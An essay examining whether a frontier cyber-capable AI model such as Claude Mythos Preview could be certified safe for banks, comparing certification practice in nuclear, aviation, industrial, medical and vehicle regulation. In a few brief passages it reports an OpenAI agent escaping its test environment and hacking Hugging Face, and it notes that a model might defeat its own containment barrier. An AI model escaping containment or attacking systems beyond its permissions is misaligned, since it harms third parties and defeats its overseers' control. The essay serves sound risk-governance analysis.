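# Can a frontier AI model be certified safe enough for a sector such as banking?

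## What certifying a model would mean, and why banks face the question

Certification is a formal statement, by a party with the authority to make it, that a defined thing meets a stated criterion for a stated use. Aviation authorities certify aircraft in this way. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Whether anyone could certify one became a pressing question for banks in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at breaking into software, and kept it from general release. Banks run on old, tightly connected software, so they had reason both to fear the model and to want it.

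### Mythos Preview reaches the banks

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, the model chained several flaws together to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic wrote that the model had found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. A cyber-capable model is one that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help.

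Developers had already patched those examples. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a sort of fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the company has not changed its account but does not reveal the flaw in the meantime. So in April, outsiders had to trust Anthropic for much of the claim.

Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and simulating attacks on their own systems. The launch partners were mostly technology and security firms, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it aimed to offer models of this class widely one day, but first had to make progress on safeguards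 that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs".

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to the Treasury to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Those called included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs; JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Bloomberg's sources for these details were unnamed, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, discussed the meeting on television and said Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Bloomberg also noted that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned a financial institution. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a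 hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

Unequal access to the model quickly became a grievance. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs told investors that they had it, and Gulf Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Bank of America and Citigroup were testing it too. Some banks without it asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution with access. Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Mint. According to it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, wanted the European Commission and European governments to press for access.

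In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It added that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access to such capabilities. On 6 October it opened a scheme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals apply according to their work. The scheme lets them use Anthropic's strongest models with fewer of the usual blocking filters. In six months, Anthropic had gone from a decision to withhold one model to a standing system in which it decides who may use which capabilities.

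### What supervisors made of it

Reactions among the officials who oversee banks ranged from alarm to near indifference. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us" at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings, where discussion of it displaced the planned agenda. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said she did not think a governance framework for such models existed. Both remarks appear in *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), a Financial Times report from the meetings carried by the Irish Times. In Canada, the banking supervisor, OSFI, wrote to the technology and risk chiefs of banks and insurers on 29 April. It warned that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that banks would have less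 time to fix a flaw before someone used it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

Three European supervisory sources told Reuters in April that supervisors were "not yet overly concerned" about Anthropic's new model and were handling the matter through their existing cyber-resilience processes. The ECB planned to raise it in its regular dialogue with banks and had not scheduled a special meeting with their top management, according to Business Standard's *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (2026). Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, said the model was causing no panic there and that he thought it right to limit access for now.

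Some also suspected that the warnings of danger were partly a sales pitch. Angeloni, in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, pointed out that "dangerous" means effective in the software market, and effective products sell, but he concluded that the alarm was justified in this case. A senior executive at a big bank also expressed doubt, telling the Financial Times, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious." The executive had not been able to test the model, and neither had most European supervisors.

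Commercial motive is a good reason to want a second opinion, and the British government's AI Security Institute provided one fairly soon. It tested the model, and on 15 April the government wrote to Anthropic that it was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". The institute has no product to sell, so its finding makes pure hype hard to believe. But the finding compares models with one another and does not measure how likely a bank is to lose money or stop making payments because the model exists. Someone who fully accepted it could still reasonably side with the calmer Europeans.

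According to Realtid's *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* (2026), the ECB's head of supervision, Claudia Buch, wrote on 7 July to the chief executives of the roughly 110 banks it supervises directly, asking each for an action plan against AI-driven cyber threats by 31 October. The ECB did not accept lack of access to Mythos as an excuse, since the threat exists whether or not a bank has the tool. On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe".

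Throughout, supervisors demanded that banks patch faster, plan for recovery and check their suppliers. They have power over banks, but Anthropic decided whether to release its model, under whatever pressure Washington chose to apply. Bailey had to ask Anthropic to brief the world's financial regulators on what the model could do. He was also unsure when to introduce rules. In April he said that rules made too early might miss the target or distort the technology's development, but that if they came too late, "things can get out of control".

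### Bailey's letter to the G20

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 28 August 2026, he made a public appeal in that role, in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the technology may change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the whole market, especially because so many firms depend on a few technology providers.

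In part of the letter, Bailey advised firms to expect more vulnerabilities and faster patching. He warned that hurried patching can itself cause trouble if testing and recovery do not keep pace. He wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

In the remark most relevant to certification, Bailey wrote that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports this remark and his view that supporting safe release worldwide is a priority. A press notice from the FSB (2026) added that the board was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its guidance for financial firms on adopting AI, final in October, does not fill this gap in protocols. When the draft came out, RegTech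 Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* noted that the board had not developed it specifically for frontier models and did not intend it as a new international standard.

A release protocol needs a rule for approving or rejecting a model. For that rule to rest on more than the personal judgment of the people applying it, someone must be able to define "safe enough" and check whether the model meets that definition.

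### Hazard, risk and safeguard

Suppose a bank uses a cyber-capable model to search its payment software for flaws. A hazard is a condition or behavior that can lead to harm, such as the model holding a working password to the live payment system, or any tendency to try out an attack on a machine it has no permission to touch. Risk combines how likely a harm is in a stated period with how severe it is. For example, the bank could consider the chance that the model halts payments for a day in the coming year, and what that day would cost. A safeguard is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. The bank might confine the model to an isolated copy of the software, or require a person to approve each step. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

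A certificate has to be about residual risk, because the hazard never fully goes away and safeguards sometimes fail. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advises financial companies, observes that users keep finding ways around the guardrails developers build into their models.

The Mythos case combines two separate risks. The first is that criminals or hostile states might use such a model against a bank. A bank faces this risk even if it never uses the model, and decisions about release and access affect it. The second is that the bank's own copy might do damage while working for the bank. This is a realistic concern, since *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A certificate that a model is safe enough for banking would mainly cover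 this second risk. The two risks are connected, however, because a bank that refuses the tool may leave flaws in place for an attacker to find. The FSB's October guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), lists a "diminished capacity to detect and manage cyber threats" among the risks of not adopting AI.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, licensing

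People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion follows.

An evaluation measures a model and needs no pass mark. The AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview and found it better at attack than earlier models, but a bank cannot tell from that result whether to go ahead with the model.

An audit checks whether conduct matches stated practice, so a company can pass even if its policy is bad. An auditor could check whether Anthropic's partners meet its security requirements, or whether a bank patches its systems as quickly as its policy requires.

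Certification goes further because the certifier puts its name to a declaration that the model meets a criterion. The criterion must exist beforehand, and Hassett's phrase about officials having "figured everything out" does not provide one.

A license is legal permission, which a government can grant or refuse whether or not something has been certified. When the US administration at one point restricted Mythos to US nationals, it was deciding who could use the model, not whether it was safe. A place in Project Glasswing is also a permission, but a private one, given by a company choosing its customers.

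### Three questions inside one

The question of whether someone could certify a model like Mythos for banks contains three questions, which could have different answers.

Certifying a model would require someone to set in advance how much residual risk is acceptable, in terms definite enough that a model could fail. Banks already face a related requirement. Regulators make them hold capital against operational risks, including cyber attacks, though Bloomberg notes that banks have chafed at this because operational risk is harder to measure than the risk of bad loans or falling markets. These rules set how large a loss a bank should be able to absorb, but they don't set how much risk a particular model may add.

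A usable metric for that limit would have to change when the harm to the bank changes. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but a high count could mean that the model is dangerous in an attacker's hands or that it is useful in a defender's, and the count would rise anyway if more people ran more scans. A bank with more findings is also not necessarily safer. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, worried that firms with access would turn up "more vulnerabilities than they could hope to deal with in the near future", and Anthropic now describes checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck.

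Even with a sound limit and a sound metric, a certifier would have to run enough tests, in conditions close enough to the bank's own, to show that the model meets the limit. That evidence also goes out of date. Linklaters cites an AI Security Institute finding that the cyber capability of AI models may be doubling as fast as every 4.7 months, and infers that each new generation may leave the last round of defensive testing incomplete. The evidence may stop applying even without a new model. The FSB's October guidance warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or new prompts, and a bank may well supply both soon after certification.

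## Sectors that set a number: nuclear power, aircraft and industrial control

American regulators of nuclear power and aircraft have used numerical targets for rare accidents since the 1980s, and engineers who build safety equipment for refineries and factories use a similar scale. Numerical targets work best for equipment that breaks at random. For software, human error and sabotage, these regulators and engineers mostly rely on other methods. A frontier model is software, and a bank's worries about it involve employees and attackers, so the other methods matter at least as much as the targets.

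### Nuclear power: goals for the rulebook

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors under a 1954 law that requires "adequate protection" of the public, which Congress did not define. For two decades nobody could calculate how likely a reactor accident was, so engineers designed reactors to withstand pessimistic scenarios and added layers of protection. A federal study produced the first usable method in 1975, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 created pressure to set a target. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, follows the debate from the accident to the goals the commission adopted in 1986.

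Under those goals, living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and the risk to society should be no worse than that of generating electricity in other ways. Two figures define "significant". For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Industry guidance for new reactor types translates these limits into roughly 5 early deaths per 10 million people exposed for a year, and 2 cancer deaths per million.

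Deaths are hard to calculate because they depend on where the plant is and who lives nearby, so in practice the NRC uses two subsidiary figures that depend more on the plant itself. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A large early release, meaning a large escape of radioactivity before the neighbors can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. If a plant's calculated figures are above these, the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it unchanged.

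The commission uses both figures to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. It does not use them as licensing limits, because in 1990 it judged the uncertainties too large. Instead, it presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the regulations.

### A small event tree

The core damage figure comes from probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst starts with an event that disturbs the plant and draws an event tree, which branches on whether each safeguard in turn works or fails. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path.

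A reactor that loses its connection to the electricity grid still needs power for its cooling pumps, even after it shuts down. Suppose the connection fails 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. That figure and the later ones are illustrative, but the chance that the plant's emergency generators also fail is a real estimate. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) assessed emergency power at 93 American reactors, using equipment records from 1998 to 2024 and the NRC's plant models. At plants that need one working generator out of two, the average chance of failure over a 24-hour emergency is 0.00297. Multiplying this by 0.03 gives 0.0000891 total blackouts per reactor-year, or about one in 11,000 reactor-years.

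Even in a blackout, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core for as long as the control batteries last. Say the pump fails one time in 20, in which case the crew have an hour to restore power and miss the deadline half the time. If the pump works, they have eight hours and miss the deadline one time in ten. Two branches then end in core damage:

- Pump fails, power comes back too late: 0.0000891 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0000022 per reactor-year
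- Pump works, power comes back too late: 0.0000891 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0000085 per reactor-year

Together they come to 0.0000107, or about one case of core damage in 94,000 reactor-years. That uses up roughly a tenth of the 1-in-10,000 goal. The analyst would then build trees for other starting events and add up the results without counting any accident twice. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC, gives the example of lost grid power. Losing grid power also cuts off the reactor's normal water supply, which is a starting event with its own tree, so the same accident could appear in both. An NRC report calculated the core damage risk from lost grid power for each of the 103 plants then operating.

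The one real number in this tree is given to three digits, but it is very uncertain. Ma's range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, runs from below one in a million to one in 100, partly because plants within the group differ and partly because failures are rare. Using the upper value raises the tree's total to one in 28,000. A third generator helps much less than it would if generators failed independently. Plants that need one generator out of three have an average failure chance of 0.00128, a little under half the figure for plants with two. Generators of the same kind can fail from the same cause, and they may depend on the same cooling and electrical equipment.

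Such trees depend on years of record-keeping. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) reports failure data, mostly from 2006 to 2020, for each type of component in American plants, from diesel generators and pumps to relays and fuses. The NRC uses these data in its risk models.

The results can still be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, then revised that to only twice as likely. The group also objected that a backup shutdown system on General Electric reactors had performed much worse in practice than in the assessments. I would not trust a comparison between two plants based on such figures alone. The NRC's advisory committee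 on reactor safety conceded in 1987 that nobody could calculate precise values of risk, but argued that regulators decide more consistently with the estimates than without them. That seems right for finding the weakest point in a single plant, where many of the errors affect every branch alike.

The goals leave out sabotage and economic loss, which both matter for banks. When the commission drafted the goals in 1983, it excluded sabotage because there was "no basis for measuring risk" in such cases. Unlike a storm, a saboteur can choose to strike while the generators are under repair. The commission also set no goal for economic loss, such as the loss from contaminated land. It reconsidered this after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and kept economic damage within its cost-benefit analyses. A bank's losses from a cyber-capable model would be mainly economic, and an attacker might well cause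 them.

### Aircraft: one in a billion

In aviation, the acceptable probability of a failure depends on how bad it would be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on rule 25.1309, describes five classes of failure. The last column of the table gives the matching level in DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
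|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few serious injuries or deaths | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

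The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing an overall accident target among possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the target as less than one accident caused by system failure per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

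A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer demonstrates the figure by flying. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, much as in the event tree. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present at most one-thousandth of the time, and a second failure, which would be catastrophic in combination with it, occurs once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives a catastrophic failure rate of at most one in a billion hours. A separate requirement forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Even when a design meets the numerical target, the FAA may want other evidence.

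The FAA exempts certain cabin equipment from its probability requirement and asks instead for particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Emergency evacuations vary so much that the agency could not define scenarios in which to test how likely the equipment is to fail.

Another reason software gets different treatment is that it does not wear out as a pump does. A flawed program fails whenever the conditions that trigger the flaw arise, and engineers rarely know how often that will be. The FAA accepts that testing every state a complex system can enter may be impossible or take too many tests. It therefore recognizes "development assurance", a set of disciplined activities during design that make errors less likely, with more rigor where the consequences are worse. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D. Developers of Level A software have to trace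 each requirement to the code that carries it out, and account for code that no requirement explains. If a program releases a brake only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, for example, they must also show through tests that each condition can change the result by itself.

Meeting these objectives is meant to show that the developers have found the serious mistakes in the software. It does not establish that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate to any level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contrasts aircraft engines with frontier AI. It argues that an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with tests as one part of the case, whereas much of the work on arguing that AI models are safe starts from a finished model and looks for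 dangerous behavior.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

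Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It classified the failure as major in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within about four seconds. Under that classification, the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass. All the later analysis depended on the classification, so it could be consistent and still be wrong.

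Boeing did test the assumption about pilots in a simulator. But the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that the tests triggered MCAS without simulating the sensor failure that would set it off in reality. In the accidents, the failed sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to find the real problem amid these warnings, and before the first crash their manuals did not explain MCAS.

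The FAA was supposed to catch such mistakes, but it delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, and had done so with much of the work on MCAS. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how MCAS had changed.

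Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements part of that change by emphasizing clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. A manufacturer that relies on the crew to act should now verify that the warning appears and that pilots will recognize it and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. The FAA still does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. Analysts may treat the pilot's response as successful if the warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive.

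A bank would make a similar assumption if it relied on an employee to approve each step of an AI agent's work. It could at least avoid Boeing's testing mistake by trying this safeguard under the workload of an ordinary busy day, with some dangerous requests hidden among the routine ones.

### Industrial control: four levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. In the table below, the middle column applies to equipment that has to act only occasionally, and the last column to equipment in frequent or constant use.

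| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

An engineer calculates how reliable a shutdown system must be from how often an accident would be acceptable. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises too high once in ten years, and the plant's owner will accept a burst no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3.

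Engineers can support such a figure with failure data for the sensor and the valve, and with regular tests of the installed equipment. For the controller's software, they again rely on the methods used to develop it. The standard's tables recommend techniques, more strongly at higher levels. The 2010 edition lists the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults while the system is running as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward.

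### Machine learning in aircraft and reactors

Machine learning fits badly into this way of working. A network trained on examples may recognize a runway well, but no engineer wrote the rule it uses, so nobody can trace a requirement to a line of code.

Aviation regulators have responded by starting with limited uses. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Learned AI is much closer to what the agency already certifies. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, with more autonomous systems to be covered later.

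The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada issued joint principles on AI in 2024. They want more scrutiny where a failure would be more serious and where the AI does more on its own, and they expect the surrounding system to keep a plant safe if the AI goes wrong. None of these documents gives a way to calculate the failure probability of a general-purpose model.

### What a frontier model lacks

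Numerical safety targets, where they work, depend on stable designs, records of how parts fail, and physics that engineers understand well enough to predict behavior outside tested conditions.

A developer can freeze a version of a frontier model, and the file will never wear out as a diesel generator does. But the model's behavior can still change with new tools or prompts, as the FSB warned. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that it can also change with the other systems the model interacts with. Developers also replace their models within months, whereas the generator study had 27 years of records to draw on. A bank could keep one version and its surroundings fixed for a while, but it would fall behind attackers who keep updating theirs.

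A bank could collect failure data by running an agent thousands of times on the same kind of task and counting how often it exceeds its authority. This would give a usable rate for common failures under those conditions. But the bank could not calculate a rate for rare failures from the failure rates of the model's parts, as a nuclear analyst does for a plant. Pumps have failure records from many plants, but nobody has a failure rate for a layer of a neural network that could be used to estimate a bank's losses. Adding a second copy of the model as a checker would not solve this, because both copies could miss the same errors, just as one cooling fault could disable both a generator and its backup if they shared a cooling system.

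The largest difference between these sectors and frontier AI is that these sectors can rely on physics. An engineer who knows how heat weakens a seal can estimate how it will behave at temperatures nobody has tested. There is no comparable theory of when a frontier model will break its instructions, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field more generally. Even a low failure rate in normal use could mislead when someone is attacking the model, because the attacker will look for unusual inputs that make it fail.

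A bank could still measure some of the ordinary safeguards around the model, such as how often a network barrier goes down or how long staff take to cancel a password. But multiplying the chance that the model misbehaves by the chance that the barrier fails would be valid only if the two were independent, and a cyber-capable model may be able to make the barrier fail. In July, when OpenAI's agent broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, the misbehavior and the escape were part of the same attack.

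## Sectors that approve on trials and field records: medical devices and automated vehicles

Nobody can calculate an AI system's failure rate from its parts, so regulators of medical devices and automated vehicles rely on observing the whole system in use. For devices, this often means a study with patients before the product goes on sale, while vehicle regulators increasingly use crash reports from public roads. Neither method requires understanding how the model reaches its outputs, which is an advantage for a bank judging a frontier model.

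### How the FDA weighs benefit against risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats patients. It authorizes each device for an intended use, meaning a stated purpose and group of patients. The law requires "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective for that use, but sets no numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion. Reviewers instead weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness.

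The agency's guidance on that judgment, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval*, includes worksheets for four hypothetical devices. According to Infection Control Today, reviewers consider how large a benefit or risk is, how long it lasts and how likely a patient is to experience the harm. They also consider which other treatments exist and how much risk patients are willing to bear. Reviewers may therefore accept a dangerous implant for people who would otherwise die soon, but reject a safer one if an equally good treatment avoids its risks.

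The guidance covers high-risk devices and new types of device with low to moderate risk. According to National Law Review, it does not cover the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Most AI devices have taken that route. A cyber-capable model for banks could not use it because it has no approved predecessor for comparison.

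### An eye test with a pass mark

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device of its kind to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The maker's trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 of them had complete results. Expert graders used more detailed images to determine who had the disease. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild damage, or 87 percent, and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 others, or 90 percent. The targets, set in advance, were 85 percent for the first figure and 82.5 percent for the second. Because only 198 patients had the disease, the 95 percent interval for the first figure ran from about 82 to 91 percent, so the true rate could be below the target.

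The test missed one case in eight, but about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, so for many of them the alternative was no test. A false alarm led to an unnecessary appointment. The FDA could accept these errors because it knew who would take the test and what would happen to them without it. It limited the authorization to adults aged 22 or older with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, photographed with one named camera model. The trial does not show how well the software would work on children or with a different camera.

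For AI devices more generally, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers test on data kept separate from the training data and drawn from patients like those the device is intended for. It also recommends reporting results by subgroup, such as by age and sex, because a good average can hide poor performance in one subgroup.

### Updating a device within agreed bounds

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree with the FDA in advance on certain changes to its model after the device is authorized. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new application for each, as Ropes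 & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The agency issued the current version of its guidance in August 2025.

Suppose a manufacturer wants its eye-test software to work with a second camera. Its plan could commit the manufacturer to photographing several hundred new patients with both cameras, and to releasing the update only if the software still catches at least 85 percent of cases. Adding glaucoma detection would give the software a new intended use, so the manufacturer would need a new application.

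Such a plan works for changes that the maker can describe in advance. When a bank replaces one frontier model with the next, the new model has abilities that nobody listed beforehand. The bank's plan could specify the tests a replacement must pass, but not what the replacement will be able to do.

### Generative AI in medicine

Generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests, makes it hard to define a device's intended use. A patient may ask a chatbot what a blood test means, and twenty messages later ask whether to stop taking a drug. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is not even draft policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

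The paper outlines a way to rate devices by how much they do on their own and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A risk score that a doctor reads would be near the low end of the scale, and software that prescribes medication near the high end. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) described a possible "competency assessment", loosely modeled on the training of physicians. The device would first be tested on benchmarks, without patients, and then in a clinical study to confirm that it performs as intended.

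Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Monitoring might have to include the underlying general-purpose model, which often belongs to another company. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November.

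At least one product has been cleared under the existing rules. In June, UpDoc (2026) announced what it called the first FDA clearance for software that uses language models to deal with patients directly. In its example, the software detects that a diabetic patient's blood glucose is drifting, adjusts the insulin dose within limits approved by a physician, and arranges a follow-up test. The example suggests how a general-purpose technology can be cleared under a system built for narrow devices, with a physician setting limits on the most dangerous action.

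### Where an automated vehicle may drive

The vehicle equivalent of an intended use is an operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the vehicle may drive itself. A robotaxi company might start with one city's streets and add freeways later. The domain can also shrink. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

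The US federal government does not approve automated driving systems before they go on the road, but some states require permits. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers in them.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, describes how a developer can argue that a vehicle is safe without a human driver. The developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard provides long lists of hazards that the developer must either address or justify leaving out. It also calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that would reveal a bad assumption after release. If the developer assumes that the car nearly always detects pedestrians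 in time, the developer could track how often it brakes late for them. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so the developer has to decide what counts as safe enough.

Governments have usually judged the safety of automated vehicles against that of human drivers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that approval was justifiable only if the systems were expected to cause less harm than human driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than matching average human safety, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone.

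### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares the company's crashes with police-reported crashes and state mileage data for human drivers, matched by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's cars had lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower (95 percent interval, 87 to 99).

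A company study naturally invites suspicion, but an independent one now supports its main finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, report these results, which exclude freeways:

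| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes serious enough to report | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
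| Crashes with a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

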